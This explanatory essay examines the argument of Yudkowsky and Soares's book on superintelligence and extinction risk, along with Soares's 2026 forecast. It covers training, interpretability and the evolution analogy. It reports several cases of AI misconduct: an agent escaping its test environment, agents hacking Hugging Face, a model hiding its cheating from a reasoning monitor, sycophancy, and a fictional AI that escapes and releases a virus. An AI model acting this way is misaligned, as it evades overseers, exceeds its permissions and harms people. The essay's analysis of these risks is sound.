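# The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and Nate Soares's October 2026 extinction forecast

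## What Soares said in October 2026, and the book behind it

In October 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, said AI was more likely than not to end human life within ten years. He was speaking on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. When Thompson asked whether he saw a greater than 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point is how ..." *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives his reasons. It argues that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods.

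### The exchange and the headlines

The wording of the exchange comes from press reports rather than a published transcript. The fullest report is *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). In his short answer, Soares gave a lower bound but no best estimate, so 55% and 95% would both fit. He also gave one number for the whole sequence of events, without separating the chance that somebody builds such an AI by 2036 from the chance that it then kills everyone. Tech Times UK pointed out in *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) that the figure is a personal judgment, not an established scientific forecast.

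Soares also told Thompson that people can still prevent the outcome. "I don't think it's inevitable," he said. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) has a longer version of the remark, which includes "we could absolutely still stop this race". He means that governments would halt the training of general-purpose AI. He brought up C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", which advised readers to let the bomb find them doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, not cowering in fear. Soares would rather it found people "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties".

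Most of the coverage led with Soares's savings. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said. He still had a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, from his years at Google, but by his own account he stopped paying into it in about 2016. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) and a similar headline at Tech Times UK made this look like a new decision. He had stopped about six years before ChatGPT's release, so his lack of saving isn't evidence that anything in 2026 changed his mind.

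Soares's 401(k) at Google is even weaker evidence. Contributions to a 401(k) come out of wages from the sponsoring employer, and Soares left Google in 2014, so his deposits there would have ended whatever he believed about AI. His statement that he does not save at all is stronger evidence, but it is still weak evidence about any particular ten-year period. He was in his twenties in 2016, and someone that age who expected a catastrophe at any time before his sixties would have had the same reason not to save.

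Headlines at other outlets presented the forecast as a certainty. Futurism, a technology news site, ran Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, with a headline that continued "Because He's So Sure We're All Going to Die". A day later the personal finance site Moneywise published Esposito (2026), *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*. Both gave the correct figure, over 50%, beneath or alongside the headline. A forecast of "more than 50%" allows for almost a 50% chance of survival, and Soares's work is to try to raise that chance.

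One of Soares's own comparisons may have added to the confusion. He likened his confidence to that of someone about to play chess against Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster: he is sure who will win, but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. This certainty is most naturally read as applying to a world in which a superintelligent AI already exists and works against human interests. The ten-year figure also has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI. Soares can therefore be close to certain about what it would do but much less certain about the next ten years.

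### The authors and their terms

Soares has a degree in computer science and economics from George Washington University and worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google. He joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director in 2015. In 2023 MIRI shifted its main effort from technical research to warning policymakers and the public, and Soares became president. He has worked on the problem for twelve years and now campaigns about it for a living. Wilkins mentions only the campaigning, calling him a "prolific doom-monger". His co-author, Yudkowsky, was writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before current models existed.

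MIRI's original subject was *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations they did not train it on. Soares and Yudkowsky trace the phrase "AI alignment problem" to *Corrigibility*, a 2014 paper they wrote with two colleagues. Most of the difficulty is in the situations outside training. Developers can watch how a model behaves in the situations they thought to test, but they also want assurance about the others, especially those in which the model has become more capable than the people checking it.

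Soares uses *superintelligence* to mean an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, and neither does a model that outperforms mathematicians but plans badly. The tasks include persuasion, strategy, engineering and scientific research. They also include AI research, which is why Soares expects a superintelligence to be able to improve its own abilities.

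Soares objects to *general-purpose AI*, such as the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which developers train to be competent across many kinds of task. *Narrow AI* serves one field. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the structures of proteins, and other systems drive cars. According to Tech Times UK, Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and to favor narrower applications such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

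### The book and its central claim

Little, Brown and Company published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. In the first of its three parts, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how companies make AI models, why they expect such models to acquire goals that nobody wanted, and why people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The second part is a story about a fictional AI that escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on computers that nobody is watching, and eventually releases a virus. Soares told Thompson that a real escaped AI would probably move faster. The third part covers why the problem is hard to solve in time and what governments and citizens should do instead.

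Soares discusses two of the book's main ideas in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast from the week the book was published. He describes present AI systems as "grown not crafted", meaning that developers get a working system by running a training process, without designing its inner workings. He also argues that there are no retries with superintelligence. Engineers in most fields learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

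The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list within weeks. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, introduced it as the book everyone in the AI world was debating. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found it compelling and its claims credible, but Adam Becker, writing in Thompson's magazine, judged the authors sincere but "just wrong" and complained that they make no evidence-based scientific case. Clara Collier's criticism was less predictable because it appeared in *Asterisk*, a journal with roots in the effective altruism movement. She thought the book was less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and did not fully explain its premises.

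In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This conditional thesis has more qualifications than the book's title. Soares (2026) qualified it further in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, where he wrote that if somebody builds smarter-than-human AI by such methods, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die."

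"Anyone" means that the danger lies in the method, so it would make no difference if the most careful company or the most democratic country built a superintelligence first. The phrase about current techniques narrows the claim, which does not cover an AI whose makers could read and set its goals. A critic can therefore accept much of Soares and Yudkowsky's reasoning and still reject the conclusion, by arguing that methods will improve enough before anyone builds a superintelligence.

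"The most likely outcome" is weaker than "will die". Soares may have chosen the milder phrase for a general audience, since the comparison with Carlsen suggests near certainty. The difference still matters for the forecast, because if the conditional probability is 60% rather than 98%, the timing must be much more certain to keep the final figure above one half.

The thesis includes no date. A reader could accept all of it and still expect humanity to survive the century, believing that superintelligence is very hard to build or that governments will forbid it.

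### The alarm of September 2026

A resignation had already unsettled the public before Soares gave his interview. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a language model. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes his charges against both employers. Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. The book's conditional thesis, that everyone dies if anyone builds it, directly contradicts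 that theory.

Responses from people still at Anthropic gave the post unusual weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. Axios noted the standard rejoinder that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that would favor them. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested.

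The post spread much further than any earlier warning. Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with the 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference in views to timing, since American opinion had turned against data centers earlier in the year. He also cited work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

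Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares told Thompson. He also said that he drew some hope from a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because it showed part of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

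Not all of these people share Soares's estimate. In his Zeteo essay he wrote that a "slightly weaker version" of his belief had gone mainstream among AI researchers, namely that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. The difference may be slight for policy, since few people would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing, but it is large as a forecast, because somebody who puts the risk at 10% or a little above expects humanity to survive and Soares does not. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, gave 5% for extinction or something comparably bad. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a minimum, like Soares's own figure, so the actual estimate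 could be higher. Still, Coxon's colleagues confirmed only that the danger is real and that nobody has a plan for it, not that extinction is the more likely outcome.

To get from there to "more than 50%" within a decade, Soares needs all of the following to hold:

1. Developers cannot choose the goals of the AI they train.
2. The goals that the AI acquires instead are alien: no human intended them, and their fulfilment leaves no room for what people value.
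3. Developers cannot correct the error in time.
4. A superintelligence with such goals causes human extinction.
5. All of this happens within ten years, unless people stop it.

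## How AI models are trained, and why the authors say nobody can choose their goals

The first item on that list, that developers cannot choose the goals of the AI they train, depends on how training works. A language model's answers come from its *weights*, billions of numbers that determine what the model does. An automatic procedure sets these numbers, whereas an engineer who writes a chess program decides what every line does.

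*A Full Description of an LLM*, on the book's website, explains how one model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained. Meta released the model in 2024, and anyone can download its 405 billion weights (the "405B" in its name). Newer models are more capable and more complicated, but companies seldom publish details of how they train their best ones.

### From random numbers to a chatbot

Meta's engineers designed the structure of the model's calculations. They split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gave each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary a list of 16,384 numbers. The lists for a passage go through 126 layers of calculation. Part of each layer, called attention, mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "right" can be different after "turn" than after "you are". After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming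 next.

At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. Training consists of running the model on text that people wrote, comparing its prediction with the token that actually follows, and changing every weight slightly. The method is called *gradient descent*. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight is:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct token. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, is how fast the loss would rise if the weight w alone increased a little. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss.

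A toy model with two weights shows how the rule works. The model predicts whether "pepper" or "vinegar" comes after "salt and", and it receives those two words as the numbers 1 and 2. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so s = 1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂. The probability of "pepper" is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Random starting weights of 0.2 and −0.3 give s = −0.4 and p = 0.40, so the model rates "vinegar" as more likely. The next word in the training text is actually "pepper". If the loss is L = −ln p, the gradients are (p − 1) × 1 = −0.60 for the first weight and (p − 1) × 2 = −1.20 for the second. With η = 0.1, the weights move to 0.26 and −0.18, which gives s = −0.10 and raises p to 0.47. The second weight moved twice as far because changing it has twice the effect on s.

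Meta did this with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 38 septillion computations (38 followed by 24 zeros). Predicting text well requires many other skills. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model needs some method of multiplying to continue it reliably.

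This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues documents. Developers then train it further to be an assistant. In the 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares and his host, Spencer Greenberg, described the usual steps. People write examples of good answers for the model to train on. People also compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers often train a second model to predict these choices and automate the rating. Soares added that recent "reasoning" models are also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as math puzzles. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and if its answer is correct, the training procedure changes the weights to make similar reasoning more likely.

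### What developers specify

Developers therefore choose the layout, the data and the scores, and they can give the running model written instructions, but they never write a goal into the weights. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies do have ordinary, readable code, but that this code runs the machinery that adjusts the weights. They think some engineers bristle at the statement that nobody understands AI because those engineers know a great deal about the process of growing a model and assume the statement refers to it.

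Even the layout owes a lot to trial and error. Llama uses a component called SwiGLU, which researchers found by trying many formulas to see which worked best in training. They offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

People who don't expect extinction also describe AI as grown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard made a similar comparison with a tomato plant in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025).

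Soares concludes that when a model tries to escape from a test environment, nobody can find the line of code responsible and switch it off. On Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. He said OpenAI couldn't directly edit the model to reduce the flattery, so it told the model to stop, which largely failed. He didn't mention that OpenAI also withdrew the update, but going back to an earlier version doesn't involve editing the model either.

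Another weakness of scores is that different weights can get the same score in training but make different predictions on new text. In the toy model, weights of −0.5 and 0.2 give "pepper" a probability of 0.47 after "salt and", just as the trained weights of 0.26 and −0.18 do. But if a different phrase enters the model as the numbers 2 and 1, the trained weights give "pepper" a probability of 0.58, and the alternative weights give it 0.31. A second example would be enough to determine two weights, but a large network can usually fit its training data about equally well with many different sets of weights.

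Soares thinks something like this happened with flattery. Developers reward a model when users give its answers a thumbs up, and most of the time a helpful answer and a flattering one earn the same reward. If none of the raters is prone to delusions, the ratings don't distinguish a model that helps people from one that tells them whatever pleases them. The difference appears later, when a user having a psychotic episode asks whether he is the chosen one.

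### Why success on hard tasks looks like wanting

The book goes on to argue that training for success on hard tasks produces systems that want things. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines "want" by behavior. A system wants certain outcomes if it reliably steers the world toward them, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings about them. Soares had used the same definition in an earlier post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, where he imagined a blender that spits out its oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. He argued that people would start to talk about the blender's goals, whatever mechanism they found inside it.

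In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how this sort of behavior could develop gradually. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, then go inside to inspect the burrow. When he moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she came out, dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp changed her routine after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Similarly, a driver who has memorized a list of turns is lost when a road closes, while one who has learned the map can find another route.

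More capable animals and machines cope with a wider range of obstacles. Gradient descent strengthens whatever raises the score, so once tasks are long and varied enough, it should favor planning and persistence over memorized routines. For example, when a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, a chain of reasoning that stops at the first difficulty earns nothing. Noticing a mistake and trying another method often leads to the answer, so training rewards persistence without any developer having to ask for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working.

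In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the book's argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. They compare consciousness to the blood in a human arm, which a robot arm doesn't need to lift a box. They guess that present AIs are probably not conscious and that a superintelligence need not be, but they say an AI that covers the planet with its own infrastructure would be equally lethal either way.

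Some computer scientists object to saying that AI "wants" things. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all. If the objection is only to the word "want", the authors can speak of steering instead without changing their argument.

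A more serious difficulty is that a model could persist within a task without having a goal that outlasts it. It could plan a long piece of work, get around every obstacle, finish, and then do equally well on the opposite task for the next customer. It would meet the definition of wanting, but only for the length of each task. The danger the book describes comes from an AI that pursues the same goals across all its tasks, including goals that nobody assigned to it.

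Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that customers want AIs that take initiative, and that when a model has seemed lazy, its developers have retrained it to push harder. They also doubt that training can separate a tendency to do useful work from a tendency to persevere, especially on problems as hard as finding medical cures. These are good reasons to expect increasingly persistent AIs, but weaker reasons to expect a persistent AI to carry one set of aims from job to job.

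### How much researchers can read

A trained model's *learned goals* are whatever it actually steers towards, which may differ from what its developers trained it to do. If developers could read these goals directly, they could at least check what training had produced. *Interpretability* is the field that tries to explain what the numbers inside a model do. Most of its work concerns *activations*, the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. Explaining why the weights produce those activations is harder.

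Looking at the raw numbers does not help. Soares spent two minutes and four seconds reading out the first thirty-two of Llama's 16,384 numbers for the word "right". He calculated that reading the whole list would take more than seventeen hours, and said he still would not know what the word means to the model.

Researchers have nevertheless found meaningful patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares praise one example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. In 2024 many models claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small version of Llama while it made this mistake and found strong activity in parts of the model that usually respond to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right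 answer. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration but noted that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without research.

Other results relate more closely to goals. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers found a pattern inside GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". It is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it makes the model misbehave more, and suppressing it makes the model misbehave less. Researchers have found similar patterns for flattery and secrecy, so they can detect and adjust some traits without understanding the whole model.

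Most such methods can find only what a researcher thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this limit using two copies of a model. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, not for true or readable descriptions, so a description can be fluent and wrong. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, recommends using the method to generate hypotheses that investigators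 then check by other means.

Single neurons have turned out to be more useful than many researchers assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviors that the modification had introduced. The comparison needs a baseline, and nobody has a version of a new model that is known to be safe. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who checked only the model's answers would have thought the training had worked.

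Researchers disagree sharply about how far efforts to understand neural networks have got. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published a 26,000-word post arguing that the networks are easier to understand than most people think. His evidence included a neuron in an early image-recognition model that has long puzzled researchers because it responds to both cars and cats. He says it responds to a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), an article from Newsroom America, also quotes skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

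Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the field has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to the understanding it would need. These fractions are opinions, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. The authors' comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is more informative. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant and how changing that number would affect its play, but no one can do that for a large language model.

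Two leading laboratories have moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer AI models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it had turned to problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of models completely, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

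Part of the urgency is that an easier way to inspect models is becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning in English, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected this. *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalized a model for writing down thoughts about cheating, and the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

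### Unreadable or unchosen?

All of this supports the claim that developers cannot check a model's goals by inspecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that developers cannot choose those goals, which opacity alone doesn't establish. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They selected for behavior and got the temperament they wanted. Training might work the same way, and there is some evidence that it can, since Anthropic found that stories about admirable AIs improved a model's conduct in situations very unlike the stories. Goodfire hopes to go further and use interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each piece of data.

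Yudkowsky and Soares answer that being able to read an AI's mind would not mean being able to shape it, so even a great advance in interpretability would leave most of the work undone. Soares also argued on Clearer Thinking against relying on selection for good behavior. He said that good behavior in training is not evidence either way about whether an AI has the intended goals, because an AI with odd drives will also behave well if those drives happen to coincide with its makers' intentions for as long as training lasts. A cattle breeder does not face this problem, because he can watch his animals in nearly every situation that matters to him and they never become cleverer than he is.

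This is a strong argument against trusting a model just because it has behaved well so far. But it also limits the authors' claim, because if good behavior fits both explanations, developers may have given the model the goals they intended without being able to prove it. Soares recognizes this and relies on other evidence, chiefly the cases where models go wrong and an analogy with human evolution. If developers can't verify a model's goals, building a superintelligence is a risk of unknown size, which may be reason enough not to build it. To support the forecast that everyone would die, the authors also have to show that the goals will almost certainly be wrong.

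### One model, many characters

The discussion so far is based on the assumption that a language model has goals of its own. The same model can write convincing lines for a saint and a swindler in one story, and it isn't obvious that either character's goals, or any others, belong to the model itself.

Marks and colleagues answer that pre-training produces something like an author who can write countless characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. If this account is complete, the goals that matter are the Assistant's. Those goals derive from human writing, so they should be fairly familiar, and developers can shape them by changing the character. Marks and colleagues call this the "operating system" view, because the model merely runs the character. The opposite extreme is what they call the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster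 from horror fiction, in which the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

Their evidence is mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem. It continued the text as if it were part of a file of computer code, much as a model fresh from pre-training might. If the chat persona were a mask over a monster with its own plans, removing the formatting would presumably have revealed some sign of those plans.

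Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model is a neutral simulator. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice proposing a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, Claude would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message by reporting how the coin had landed. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The pattern held across many variations, but before its assistant training the same model generally treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. That training had evidently left a preference that operates even when the model isn't writing the Assistant's lines. This supports the authors' view that models can have stable goals. It fits less well with their view that nobody can choose those goals, because Anthropic was trying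 to instill an aversion to poisoning cities.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of characters by imagining an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. Similarly, they argue, learning to produce kind words doesn't make a model kind, and what lies behind the mask "isn't very human-like at all".

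The actress analogy is a good reply to anyone who infers that a model is kind from its kind words. It is weaker evidence that the model has purposes of its own. An actress has a life and ambitions apart from her role, but whether a language model has anything similar is disputed.

The answer may also change as training changes. Marks and colleagues note that programs starting from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. Such a program tries to win without playing any character. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their account became less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly expanded the later stages of training. But they expect that much more training of this kind would give a model more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character.

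## Why the authors expect the learned goals to be alien

Developers who cannot choose an AI's goals might still get lucky. Training could produce goals close to the ones they intended, or at least goals that people could live with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", that neither is likely. They rely heavily on parables and analogies, but the underlying argument has four premises:

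1. Many different goals would earn an AI the same score in training.
2. Training does not single out the goal that the developers intended.
3. The differences between these goals show once the AI has options it never had in training.
4. Of all the goals that fit the training, very few leave room for people.

The authors add in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, that the AI would pursue something that looks pointless to people, and that human extinction would be a side effect. They say this could happen without anyone asking the AI for anything evil or foolish, and without the AI resenting its instructions.

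### Many goals, one score

If a company trains an AI to paint a barn red, the AI might come to care about red barns, or it might instead come to like bright colors, smooth arm movements, or approving looks from the person watching. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely acquire a mixture of such preferences, any of which could get the barn painted. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who has defended the book against several reviewers, points out that this example doesn't rely on evolution, although one reviewer answered it as if it did.

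Further training removes the model's unwanted preferences only when they lower its score. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with squirrels. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring and breed, but it would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to get through the winter long before any such brain existed, and an urge to hide nuts was enough. The urge is crude, and in a handful of studies squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of their nuts, apparently because they forgot where they had put them. The authors expect gradient descent to take similar shortcuts by strengthening whatever most easily improves the score. They suspect this is how chatbots whose developers wanted them to be helpful acquired an urge to flatter.

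A crude urge may do little harm while an AI has few options. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's models may only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training. They think a superintelligence would encounter such situations constantly, because it could invent options that nobody had before. They quote Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who warns that a system whose goal depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the rest to extreme values.

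Suppose an AI divides ten hectares of land between factories and gardens, and its goal counts only the factories. During training it can convert no more than three hectares, so seven hectares of garden survive and people are satisfied with the result. Later it becomes able to convert all ten. Its best plan is now ten hectares of factories and no gardens, although its goal has not changed. In problems like this one, where the AI maximizes a weighted sum under linear limits, there is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. Yudkowsky and Soares say that something similar tends to happen in messier problems. The reasoning applies to an AI that maximizes some outcome, but not obviously to one that stops when a job is done.

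The last premise is that acceptable goals are rare. People have nothing against prime numbers, but they don't care whether their houses contain a prime number of stones. Yudkowsky and Soares think human happiness would be equally irrelevant to the aims of most AIs.

*Human Values Are Contingent* traces kindness to an accident. Early humans needed to predict one another, and because their brains were much alike, the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. The authors think this imagining was never fully separate from a person's own feelings, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI starts with no nerves for pain and no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. The authors call this story oversimplified and partly a guess. They would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species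 cared about creatures unlike themselves.

Friendly goals could be rare without being unlikely, because training doesn't draw goals at random. Suppose a million goals fit the training equally well and ten of them leave room for people. If all million were equally likely, the chance of getting one of those ten would be one in 100,000. If each of the ten were 100,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance would be about one half. Nobody knows how to measure these likelihoods for a real model, so the authors need a reason to believe that training does not strongly favor friendly goals. Their best-known reason is the example of human evolution.

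### The comparison with evolution

In this comparison, natural selection corresponds to the training process, and success is measured only by genes passed on. Human ancestors who got enough calories left more descendants. They had to eat long before anyone knew about nutrition, so a gene could much more easily tie the pleasure of eating to the taste of sugar than to the idea of healthy food. Sweet foods were generally nourishing at the time, so the liking for sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproduction.

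Then people became clever enough to change what there was to eat. They made foods far sweeter than anything their ancestors could have found, many of them unhealthy, and eventually made sucralose, which tastes like sugar but has almost no calories. Similarly, sexual desire reliably led to children until people invented contraception. Even biologists who know what natural selection favored use contraception, because learning what a process selected for doesn't make people want it.

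Yudkowsky and Soares are glad of the result, since the same process produced love, friendship and beauty. But they argue that AI developers are now in natural selection's position, and that the new minds may discard what the developers care about as readily as people discard the calories.

The comparison is not quite as bleak as the authors make it. Many people want children for their own sake, and there are more than eight billion humans, so natural selection did produce some of what it selected for, even though contraceptives are widely available. Still, it would have been hard to predict sucralose from the ancestral environment alone, and the authors expect an AI's eventual preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training.

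Part of this carries over easily to gradient descent. Both procedures change the inside of a mind according to its outward results, without checking the motive behind a success. Both also tend to keep the first mechanism that works.

However, natural selection and gradient descent work with very different amounts of information. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the results of natural selection had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, and that selection could add only a few bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. At two bytes each, Llama's 405 billion weights occupy about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome.

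The authors think this difference makes matters worse. A genome has no space for a complete guide to when lying is useful, and human ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to lie safely, so actually being honest was a simple solution. A large network has space for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound honest in each kind of conversation without any general attachment to honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions, but they think it is much weaker than evolution's.

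A critic of the book draws the opposite conclusion in *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. Natural selection depends on lucky mutations, whereas gradient descent can correct every weight after every batch of examples. The critic argues that this should make gradient descent better at removing bad habits and teaching complicated ideas such as human welfare. The critic also compares training to learning in a human brain, with the advantage that developers choose what to reward, while a person's brain can make cruelty or cheating feel good whatever the parents intended.

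A large network could use its extra capacity to store a detailed understanding of honesty or of when dishonesty goes unnoticed. Which one training strengthens depends on the examples and on how well the raters can tell honest answers from dishonest ones, and the comparison with evolution is not enough to predict the result.

### Would the same argument condemn our descendants?

Robin Hanson, an economist who has debated Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the book's argument proves far too much, because human values have changed before and will probably change again without AI. He asks readers to divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a large "them". Selection or training will change both groups. Nobody can predict what the large group will want, and it will be much more powerful, so by the book's reasoning it will kill the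 small one. Humanity would then have to prevent any changed and powerful descendants from existing, including human ones.

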